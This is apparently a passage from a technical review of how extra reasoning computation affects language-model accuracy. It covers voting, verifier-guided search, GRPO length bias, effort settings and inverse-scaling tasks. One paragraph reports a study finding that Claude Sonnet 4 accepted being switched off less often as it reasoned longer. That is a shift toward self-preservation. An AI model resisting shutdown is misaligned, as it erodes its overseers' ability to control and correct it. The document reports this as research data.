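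These theorems show what a transformer could do with the right weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but not that training finds those weights or that the text of a chatbot's chain reflects the computation behind its answer. The advantage of long chains over TC⁰ also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, which nobody had proved as of August 2026. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that add serial steps without adding text, by running the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers.

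Serial steps could help even a model that had learned every relevant fact perfectly. Prystawski and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on facts that never appear together in the training data. In the case they analysed, a model that has never seen two variables together gives every value of the second the same probability, because nothing in training has moved it away from an even guess. For variables it has seen together, its estimate lies between the truth and an even guess. Chaining these imperfect estimates through intermediate variables is still more accurate than guessing directly. In their experiments, a model that chose its own intermediate variables did about as well as one given the ideal ones.

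Under either explanation, a chain of thought does not help with a fact that the model never learned and cannot derive, such as an obscure person's birthday.

The simplest way to get a longer chain of thought is to ask for one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) describe a more forceful method, in which a program replaces the token that would end the text with "Wait", so the model continues. They also note that the computation needed to run a transformer grows with the square of the text's length, so a token late in a long chain takes more computation than a token in a short one. This is one reason to consider many short chains instead.

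### Many samples and a vote

A program usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program collects N answers and returns the most common one. The chains do not influence each other, so the program can generate them all at the same time.

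Voting can produce the right answer even if most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case where the right answer comes up 30% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose there are 14 wrong answers and each comes up 5% of the time. Out of 40 samples, the right answer gets 12 votes on average and each wrong answer gets two, so the right answer almost always wins.

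The outcome changes if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time and the remaining 30% is scattered across other answers. The table shows the chance that each of the two leading answers wins, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Right answer wins | Leading wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The first few votes help slightly, because they eliminate the scattered answers. After that, the vote settles on the wrong answer. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that in such a case the right answer's chance of winning is at most

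(1 − (√0.4 − √0.3)²)ᴺ ≈ 0.993ᴺ,

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The wrong answer's share of the votes stays close to 40% throughout. A user who sees only the winner gets the wrong answer almost every time, but a user who also sees the share can tell that most of the samples disagreed with it.

In logical induction, a trader who keeps backing a false statement loses money once the deductive process refutes it, and so loses influence over the price. A vote among a language model's sampled answers doesn't correct errors this way, because the thousandth sample is as likely to repeat a common mistake as the first.

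Voting among sampled answers often selects a wrong one. Li and Long sampled nine answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. With gpt-4.1-mini, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one 28.4% of the time, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this happened 27.2% of the time. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems.

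*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single sample with a vote over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second. Accuracy can rise in this way because voting loses little on questions where the right answer was already rare and can gain a lot where the right answer narrowly leads. On any single question, accuracy improves steadily with more samples only if the right answer is the most common one, although the *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists steady improvement as a property of voting.

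Bahuguna's two models had no training in long reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested models with such training by switching a reasoning mode on and off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The questions that a model still gets wrong may therefore look more like the case of 30% against 40%. However, reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the answer, so the overall harm to voting was smaller than the matching errors alone would suggest.

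Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset and found none that reliably beat a plain count of votes. Selecting among samples seems more useful for saving computation. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured, early in each chain, the share of tokens that remain unsettled until the last layers of the network. They stopped the chains with a low share and held a vote among the rest, which matched or beat ordinary voting with about half the computation. Stopping the vote early can also save computation. On grade-school mathematics problems, Li and Long stopped as soon as one answer led by three votes, or after nine samples. For the Qwen model, this was as accurate as a vote over 17 samples and used 21% of the tokens.

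A developer can also let another round of reasoning overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes "rescues", which replace a wrong answer with a right one, from "regressions", which do the opposite. Overruling helps only if rescues outnumber regressions, which depends on the ability to recognise a right answer.

### Search with a checker

If a checker can recognise right answers perfectly, a right answer no longer has to be common. It only has to turn up once. If each independent sample has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 50 samples is right is

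1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 90 independent samples is correct is about 99%. A vote over the same samples would fail whenever some wrong answer came up more than 5% of the time.

The formula requires the model to have a 5% chance of solving the particular question. A 5% average over many questions is not enough, because the model might always solve one question in twenty and never solve the others. With 50 samples per question, that model would still solve only one in twenty.

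The checker's accuracy matters just as much. Suppose it passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If 500 of 10,000 samples are right, all 500 pass, along with 95 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so about 84% of the answers that pass (500/595) are right. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't raise this 84%. If the checker instead passes 10% of wrong answers, only about a third of the answers that pass are right.

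The Lean software is close to a perfect checker for proofs, provided that the formal statement matches what people intended. Tests of a computer program are weaker because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. For an essay or a medical opinion, the checker may have to be another language model, which can also make mistakes. Some searches also check unfinished chains of reasoning, so that they can drop the unpromising ones and continue the rest.

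Mirtaheri and colleagues tested the sampling formula on small transformers. They gave the transformers a list of connections between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and asked which destination could be reached. The route passed through a series of junctions with wrong turns. A program could check any proposed route exactly by looking up each connection in the list.

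Models trained to write only the shortest route could not tell the turns apart, so they effectively guessed at every junction. For a route with d sections, their chance of success was about 1/(3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹), which is 1 in 48 for three sections and 1 in 768 for five. On the three-section task, the success rate over many samples followed the formula for at least one success in repeated independent tries. By that formula, finding a five-section route with 90% probability would take about 1,770 samples. A model trained to explore and turn back at dead ends solved the five-section task every time with one longer chain of thought.

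This gap arises because the task's steps have to be done in order, as with the swapped cups. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested full-sized reasoning models on a version of the task with two separate paths. Below a certain chain length, voting over more samples did not help, because the answer from a chain that stops well short of the destination is only a guess. The researchers chose these tasks for their serial structure and expect the best mix of long chains and many samples to depend on the problem.

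### Long agent runs

An agent run begins with a goal, such as repairing a program, and a set of tools, such as a search engine or a computer that can run code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model finishes or reaches a limit. If the text grows too long for the model to read, the software has to shorten or summarise the earlier parts, so a long run can lose information.

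Mistakes can build up over a run, so long runs, like searches, depend on checking. If 100 steps must all go right and each does 99% of the time, the run succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the agent tests its work and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, each step fails only 0.1% of the time and the run succeeds about 90% of the time.

Tools can reduce logical uncertainty, as when a model runs a calculation, or empirical uncertainty, as when it searches the web. If an agent with a search engine becomes more accurate as it works longer, its accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from thinking.

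### How training lengthens the chain

Developers usually train reasoning models on questions with answers that a program can check. In a widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

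If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in those with a negative advantage less likely.

Although the reward does not depend on length, training on right answers will favour longer chains if they are right more often. Mirtaheri and colleagues observed this on their route-finding task. A model trained on short chains occasionally took a wrong turning, went back and still reached the destination, which produced a chain longer than any in its training data. The researchers collected the model's successful chains, trained it further on them, and repeated the process. On the three-section task, the share of valid routes rose from 21% to 92% after four rounds, and the chains became longer.

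The best-known case of lengthening is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. Its responses grew steadily longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason and reflect on its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth may have come from the form of the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce.

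GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer of 500 tokens with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of about 0.00116 per token, and a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens with the same advantage gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, short ones get stronger encouragement per token.

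Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation and called the result Dr. GRPO. This stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before. The researchers also found phrases such as "wait" and "aha" in the output of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, so reinforcement learning did not create this self-correction. Such phrases were more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero but did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

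Later work disagrees about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than with right answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance out, but is stronger in GSPO, a related method.

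In the route-finding experiment, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained only on successful chains, so a weak penalty on long wrong answers cannot explain why the chains grew longer. Evidently, training can lengthen chains because the extra length helps. Both causes may have lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, and the growth in average length is not enough to tell how much each contributed. Growth in the length of right answers is better evidence that a model has learned to use extra thinking than growth in the length of wrong ones.

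### Length penalties and learned modes

Long chains of thought use a lot of compute, so developers also train models to keep them short. A common approach is to multiply the reward for a right answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of thinking tokens and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 falls to about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and about 0.61 after 5,000.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, object that such a penalty puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions. The penalty per token is the same, but the best length can still differ between questions. At this penalty, thinking for 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to more than about 60%. If the chance is already 95% after 1,000 tokens, the extra thinking can't raise it enough to be worthwhile. A model that responded perfectly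 to the penalty would therefore think longer where it helped more, in line with the value of computation.

Kassenaar and colleagues point out that training can fall short of this ideal when the penalty is combined with GRPO. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only slightly, due to length. GRPO divides these differences by the rewards' tiny standard deviation, which produces advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers. Training effort then goes into shortening answers instead of solving harder problems.

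Their alternative is to let the model choose how long to think. The first token of each response selects one of three modes: NoThink, Short or Long. A right answer after L further tokens earns

- 1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ in NoThink mode,
- 1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ in Short mode,
- 1.0 in Long mode, whatever the length.

A wrong answer scores zero, and a response that doesn't choose a mode loses half a point. Among correct answers, NoThink scores highest up to about 800 tokens, Short from about 800 to about 3,000, and Long above that.

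These rewards alone did not keep the model using all its modes. A mode with a small early advantage appears more often, so training reinforces it more, until the model stops using the others. Kassenaar and colleagues saw this happen in an earlier version with two modes, trained on puzzles in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Extra thinking rarely turned a failed attempt at these puzzles into a correct answer, so the model had little to gain by choosing well between modes. The labels also stopped matching the length of the answers, and both "short" and "long" answers ran to about 1,000 tokens.

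For the three-mode version, the researchers switched to mathematics problems of varied difficulty. During training, they forced the modes to differ by counting an answer as wrong if it ran past 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode. They also required some use of every mode at the start, and added a correction that favoured whichever modes the model was using too little.

The resulting model used all three modes. On MATH-500, it scored 0.782 against 0.796 for the original model, and its average response fell 41%, from about 4,800 tokens to about 2,800. On grade-school problems, it used 76% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 0.831 to 0.781. On AIME problems, which come from a much harder competition, it used only about 13% fewer tokens, and its accuracy hardly changed. It used NoThink most often for the easiest MATH-500 problems and Long most often for the hardest, although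 its training did not use the difficulty labels.

These results come from three training runs of one small model with 1.5 billion weights, and the researchers set the penalties and limits on thinking by hand. They show that a model can learn to adjust how much it thinks to a penalty someone else has chosen, but not whether models divide their effort well without such help.

In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model to answer in either a long or a short mode, then applied reinforcement learning only to the token that selects the mode. This took about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods. Even before the reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to short mode carried information about a problem's difficulty. When Kim and colleagues used short mode only where this probability was at least 0.75, the model answered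 62 of the 500 MATH-500 problems in that mode and got 93.6% of them right. Overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% when the model always used long mode. With a threshold of 0.70, the model answered 155 problems in short mode and overall accuracy fell to 82.2%.

A program can also stop a chain early without further training, but it is hard to tell when the model's answer will no longer change. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, first tried stopping as soon as the model's confidence in its current answer was high. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy was 0.44, compared with 0.55 for full-length chains, because the model was often confident in a wrong answer partway through.

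The paper's own method, TRACE, looks at several recent steps in the model's reasoning chain. At each step, it gets the model's current answer and a confidence score without disturbing the chain. It then combines the share of recent steps that gave the same answer with the average confidence in that answer. For example, if an answer appears in four of the last five steps with an average confidence of 0.9, and the two parts have equal weight, the score is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. TRACE stops the chain when the score passes a set threshold. Across several models, it used 25–30% fewer tokens than full-length chains, and average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of theirs.

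## How accuracy changes with more thinking

The first of the five properties, that accuracy rises with computation, is the easiest to test. A tester gives one model the same questions at several effort settings and changes nothing else. The comparison has to stay within one model, because a better-trained model may need less time. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Comparing only those two results would wrongly suggest that spending less time improves accuracy.

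### One model at several settings

The Chinese company DeepSeek published such a comparison for its model V4.1-Flash in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model's prompt contains an effort level from 1 to 100. During training, DeepSeek sampled answers at several effort levels, penalized length less at higher levels, and compared each answer only with others at the same level. The finished model has the same weights at every level.

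Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Accuracy didn't fall on any test, but the gains varied widely. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by 1.3 points to 90.9%. Apex accounted for more than half of the total gain across the eight tests, and the other seven gained a little under 5 points on average.

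DeepSeek also tested the model as a coding agent. Over the same range of effort, its score rose from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The main text describes these gains as steady. However, in an appendix that repeats both tests with three different agent programs, accuracy plateaued or dipped at intermediate settings in most of the six comparisons, although more effort always produced longer runs.

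An outside test, *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), found a larger effect. V4.1-Flash solved 32 of 84 simulated scientific discovery tasks at its default effort and 57 at maximum effort. The limit on tokens per call also rose, from 16,384 to 393,216, so some of the improvement may have come from no longer cutting the model off. A stronger model led V4.1-Flash by 46 percentage points when V4.1-Flash ran at default effort and by 17 when it ran at maximum, so the larger budget closed more than half of the gap.

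More effort does not always improve results. Vending-Bench tests how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on it at high effort, a setting below the maximum. In an agent task like this, the effort setting changes more than the amount of thinking, because according to Anthropic it affects every token in Claude's response, and lower effort means fewer tool calls. A model on a low setting may do worse because it has gathered less information, so results on self-contained questions are better evidence about logical uncertainty.

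### The shape of the curve

In 2024, OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, and the paper *Large Language Monkeys*, on repeated sampling, popularised graphs of performance against the logarithm of computation. On such a graph the points often lie close to a straight line:

accuracy = α + β log₂(tokens).

Each doubling of the tokens then adds β points of accuracy. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raises accuracy as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but takes eight times as many extra tokens.

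DeepSeek's averages would give a β of about 7, since 2.5 times the tokens is 1.32 doublings and 9.2 / 1.32 ≈ 7. β depends heavily on the questions. On Apex, the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, which is 1.57 doublings, so accuracy rose about 26 points per doubling. On GPQA Diamond, where responses at least doubled in length, accuracy rose at most 1.3 points per doubling.

The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot pass 100%. If V4.1-Flash kept gaining 7 points per doubling of tokens, it would answer every question on all eight tests correctly with about ten times the tokens it uses at maximum effort, which is implausible. It has already reached 100% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, so more thinking can't raise that score. DeepSeek found the largest gains at low and middle effort settings. The last step, up to 100, made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times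 as long but improved results only marginally.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also contains a simple model of diminishing returns on a single problem. Let p(L) be the chance of solving the problem after L tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of one more token decays exponentially:

p′(L) ≈ a·e^(−L/s),

where a and s depend on the problem. Integrating this gives

p(L) = p_max − a·s·e^(−L/s),

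so every further s tokens reduces the distance to the ceiling p_max to about 37% of what it was. Suppose the ceiling is 90%, the chance without any reasoning is 50%, and s is 5,000 tokens. The chance is then about 75% after 5,000 tokens, 85% after 10,000 and 89% after 20,000. The first of those doublings adds 9 points and the second adds fewer than 5.

This curve flattens faster than the logarithmic one, but both can be right because a test usually mixes problems with very different values of s. Accuracy on the harder problems may only be starting to climb when accuracy on the easy ones is near its ceiling, so the average can look logarithmic over a long range. DeepSeek offers its formula as a local approximation to motivate the length penalty, so the formula is an assumption that the measurements don't establish.

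Logical induction does not determine which curve shape is right. Its theorems guarantee convergence but give no useful rate, so they are equally consistent with accuracy gains of 0.1 points and 10 points per doubling of compute.

### Longer runs

Similar curves appear when the budget is measured in model calls or hours. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running an agent. Both used the same workers, which are model calls or coding agents that do the work. In the direct version, a controller reads the whole history and picks the next action in a single call. In the other, which the researchers call meta-reasoning, the controller goes through four stages: it assesses what the run has established, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out the chosen work.

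They tested both on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read.

| Model and controller | Score with 400 calls allowed | Score with 1,200 calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | about 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8, direct | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8, meta-reasoning | 56.6% | 67.2% |

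With GPT-5.5, the direct controller used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, so its flat line mostly reflects early stopping. Early stopping doesn't explain the result for Opus 4.8, where the direct controller roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, and gained 2.6 points. Whether extra computation helps therefore depends on both the model and how the surrounding software uses it, and a plateau for one agent design doesn't mean the model has reached its limit. The staged controller has its own overhead, which explains why it did worse on the smaller budget with Opus 4.8.

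DeepSeek tested agents with different deadlines. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of long programming tasks, a single V4.1-Flash agent scored 10.5% with one hour and 28.2% with twenty, a gain of about 4 points per doubling. On a version of ProgramBench with deadlines of up to 12 hours, a team of agents scored highest with 8 hours. All these agents except the controllers can run code and read the results, so their curves reflect observation as well as thinking.

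### Mathematics, and what a proof shows

Mathematics is the closest match to the setting of logical induction, because the answer to a competition problem follows from the problem and from mathematics the model has already learned. The rise in accuracy on Apex from 25.3% to 65.6% is therefore the best evidence among these results that extra computation reduces logical uncertainty. This evidence is limited to the model's answers, since accuracy doesn't measure the credence the model attaches to each one.

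The gap between answers and credences is wider in research mathematics. A system that proves a long-open conjecture has clearly succeeded at deduction, since it derived something that nobody had been able to derive before.

The proof is much weaker evidence about the system's earlier credences. Suppose two systems each prove a conjecture on the third day, and on the second day one gave it a credence of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their squared errors on the second day were 0.01 and 0.81, but they end up with the same proof. Provability induction concerns this earlier period, when a logical inductor has learned to give high credence to statements of a certain kind before they are proved. Testing a language model for it would require recording the model's credences in many unproved statements, including false ones, and waiting until the statements are proved or disproved. A famous proof doesn't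 even give a success rate, because runs that find nothing are rarely reported.

Dahal and colleagues measured the gap between these two abilities. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 olympiad-style problems that call for written proofs, with a budget of 100 calls per problem, and the staged agent earned 91.3% of the marks. Each worker ended its proof by rating its own confidence. When a correct proof was paired with an incorrect one, the correct proof had the higher rating only 55% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The controller also gave a verdict on each proof it reviewed, and the correct proof got the better verdict 88% of the time. Spending separate computation on judging the proofs therefore produced credences that ranked them much more accurately than the workers' own ratings did. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

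### Tasks on which longer thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In what they call controlled overthinking, they requested different amounts of reasoning with a prompt that contained a phrase ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a maximum number of tokens. For the OpenAI models, they used three built-in settings instead. In natural overthinking, they did not mention a reasoning budget. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

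Two of the tasks are trivial counting questions with distractions. A prompt might start with the fact that you have an apple and an orange, continue with up to five irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code, and end with the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The third task is to predict students' grades from facts such as how many hours they study and sleep. The fourth is a set of 200 logic puzzles in which the model uses verbal clues to place people and their attributes in a grid, ranging from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 cells.

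The table gives the results for the three models that the paper discusses in most detail.

| Task | Longer reasoning on request | Longer reasoning by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant probabilities | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable; R1 had no large fall | Opus 4 fell similarly; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions; o3 changed little |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 hardly changed | Opus 4 fell by less; R1 was stable; o3 was mostly noisy |
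| Grades, with no examples | Opus 4 got worse; R1 partly did; o3 was noisy | Mostly noisy or flat |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; o3 was noisy but improved on 8 × 8 grids; R1 got worse | All three got worse, R1 most of all |

The chains of thought give some idea of what went wrong. On the counting questions, models often considered the simple answer partway through, then went back to the distractions and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. On the logic puzzles, models worked through the clues in order in the shortest chains, but in the longest ones they tried one hypothesis after another and kept questioning deductions they had already made.

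Another version of the counting task imitated famous paradoxes. One question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 did worse with more reasoning, and their reasoning often began by naming the paradox. Adding distractions raised o3's accuracy. Gema and colleagues think this is because the distractions made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 no longer applied a complicated solution it had memorised.

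The models also answered questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for R1. These questions have no correct answer, so the changes are shifts in stated attitudes and don't measure accuracy.

The declines appeared on a narrow range of tasks. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate with longer reasoning, and tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones showed little decline. Gema and colleagues had to construct tasks to find the effect. Their results show that more thinking can lower average accuracy, but not how often people's ordinary questions resemble the constructed ones, such as a question about an apple and an orange surrounded by probability puzzles.

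The nine models are also old by now. V4.1-Flash never got worse with more thinking on DeepSeek's eight tests, but those are standard tests, and the older models held up on standard tests too, so the results don't settle whether newer models have overcome the problem. Some results suggest that more thinking still hurts newer models in places. One is Fable 5's result on Vending-Bench. Another comes from *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), which tested DeepSeek's V4-Flash on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the model's agreement with the answer key from 77.0% to 83.6% on questions about theory but lowered it from 64.5% to 56.8% on questions about cases. This is weak evidence of failed deduction, because the right reading of a fortune may not follow from the rules at all.

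### Long answers and hard questions

Answers get longer when the budget is higher or the question is harder, and confusing these two causes can make helpful thinking look harmful. At maximum effort, V4.1-Flash wrote 11,400 tokens per answer on the 2026 AIME and answered every question correctly. On Apex it wrote 86,100 tokens per answer and got 65.6% right, yet raising the effort had improved accuracy on both tests.

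Chen and colleagues also sampled 25 answers to each question at a fixed setting, sorted the answers into five groups by length, and correlated length with accuracy. The average correlation over 32 combinations of model and test was −0.59. If the groups pool answers to different questions, as the description suggests, this is weak evidence against long thinking, because the longest group will contain mostly hard questions and we would expect a negative correlation even if every extra token helped.

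At low effort, longer answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B were more accurate on three of the four tests. At high effort, they were less accurate on all four, with correlations between length and accuracy ranging from −0.76 to −0.97. The longer chains at low effort may be those in which the model thought long enough to find an answer, while at high effort they may be those in which it got stuck. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B, however, had negative correlations at every setting.

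It is fairer to compare short and long answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues took 48 answers to each question and held separate votes among the shorter and longer halves. The shorter half's vote was more accurate in all eight comparisons. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the difference ranged from 0.1 points on GPQA Diamond to 4 points on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. For a small Qwen model, it reached 10.6 points on HMMT.

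Question difficulty can't explain that difference, but problems that arise during the reasoning still can. If an error leads to a contradiction, the model may generate thousands more tokens trying to resolve it. Stopping it early would then produce a wrong answer sooner. The natural overthinking results of Gema and colleagues have the same weakness, since they compare long and short answers to the same question at one setting. Their controlled results are better evidence about cause because the researchers chose the budget, although the instructions to think harder could change how a model approaches a question as well as how long it spends.

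The findings in the table above differ in strength. R1's drop from 70% to 30% on the counting questions appeared only in the natural setup, so confusion may have caused the long chains. On the logic puzzles, the declines for Opus 4 and o3 were also clearer in the natural setup. Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose their own length, but the same pattern would also arise if confusion makes chains longer. Opus 4's drop on the counting questions is the most convincing case of extra thinking reducing accuracy, because it appeared in both setups.

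### Scattered errors and repeated errors

A model that gives different wrong answers each time has a different problem from one that keeps making the same mistake. Splitting error into bias and variance separates them. Suppose a model answers one question many times and is right with probability q. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean squared distance from the right answer is 1 − q, and

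1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared bias, which is the squared error of the model's average answer. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers vary. With q = 0.8, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so most of the error is variance. With q = 0.3, they are 0.49 and 0.21.

Voting can remove much of the scatter in a model's answers, so the gain in accuracy roughly indicates how much scatter there was. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort averaged 80.0% on AIME 2025 with single answers and 92.7% with a vote over 48 answers, which removed nearly two-thirds of the errors. On GPQA Diamond, voting raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 73.8%, removing about an eighth of the errors. Most of the model's mistakes on competition mathematics were therefore slips that it didn't repeat, while it more often repeated its mistakes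 on science questions.

It is less clear how longer thinking changes the balance between slips and shared mistakes. Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often with reasoning switched on suggests that thinking removes slips but leaves shared mistakes. The logic puzzle results suggest the opposite, since models that reasoned at length about the same question sometimes tracked the clues carefully and sometimes drifted from them. This inconsistency is less of a problem than a shared mistake because a user can detect it by asking again.

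### Facts, hidden rules and predictions

Deduction should help least where the answer depends on something the model never learned. SimpleQA-Verified, one of DeepSeek's eight tests, measures recall with short factual questions. More effort never lowered V4.1-Flash's score on it, and any gain was much smaller than on the hardest mathematics. Of the 73.6 points gained across the eight tests, 55.7 came from Apex, its shortlist, GPQA Diamond and a programming test, so SimpleQA-Verified and the three other tests gained about 18 combined. DeepSeek attributes performance on knowledge tests largely to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

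Inferring a rule from a few examples is harder still to classify, because several rules fit the examples and deduction alone can't show which is right. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up hidden rules for chess, Texas hold'em, dice games and blackjack and asked models to work them out. Reasoning models often did worse than comparable models without reasoning. The researchers trace the errors to three stages: breaking the problem into the wrong parts, solving a part wrongly, and drawing the wrong final answer from the parts. Changing the reasoning to address these errors improved accuracy without retraining. Because the comparison is partly between different models, it is weaker evidence about thinking budgets than testing one model at several budgets would be, but it fits the idea that more steps give an early mistake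 more chances to spread.

The third task of Gema and colleagues, predicting students' grades, resembles a small forecasting problem. In the data, hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with grades, far higher than any other factor's. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. With longer reasoning, it relied more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades much less well, and its average error grew. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, all the models had smaller errors, and longer reasoning stopped making a difference for most of them.

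*CTE-Bench* (2026) compares the effect of reasoning with the effect of information. It asked V4-Flash to predict how a change to a simulated software service would alter the service's behaviour. With neither reasoning nor revealed answers, the model scored about 25% on the steps that the change affected. Reasoning alone raised this to 34.5%, while revealing answers alone raised it to 61.2%, a gain nearly four times as large. Reasoning added 18.8 points when the model had the revealed answers, compared with 9.9 when it did not. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because the runs with and without reasoning took place about three months apart, and reasoning reduced the share of responses that software could read.

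## How well confidence matches accuracy as thinking lengthens

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly might attach a confidence of 0.7 to each answer, or 0.99. A good reasoner's confidence should match its accuracy whether it thinks briefly or at length, so testers have to measure confidence and accuracy at several lengths of thinking. Accuracy is easy to measure, but researchers have several ways to read a model's confidence, and these can give very different numbers for the same answer.

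### Reading a model's confidence

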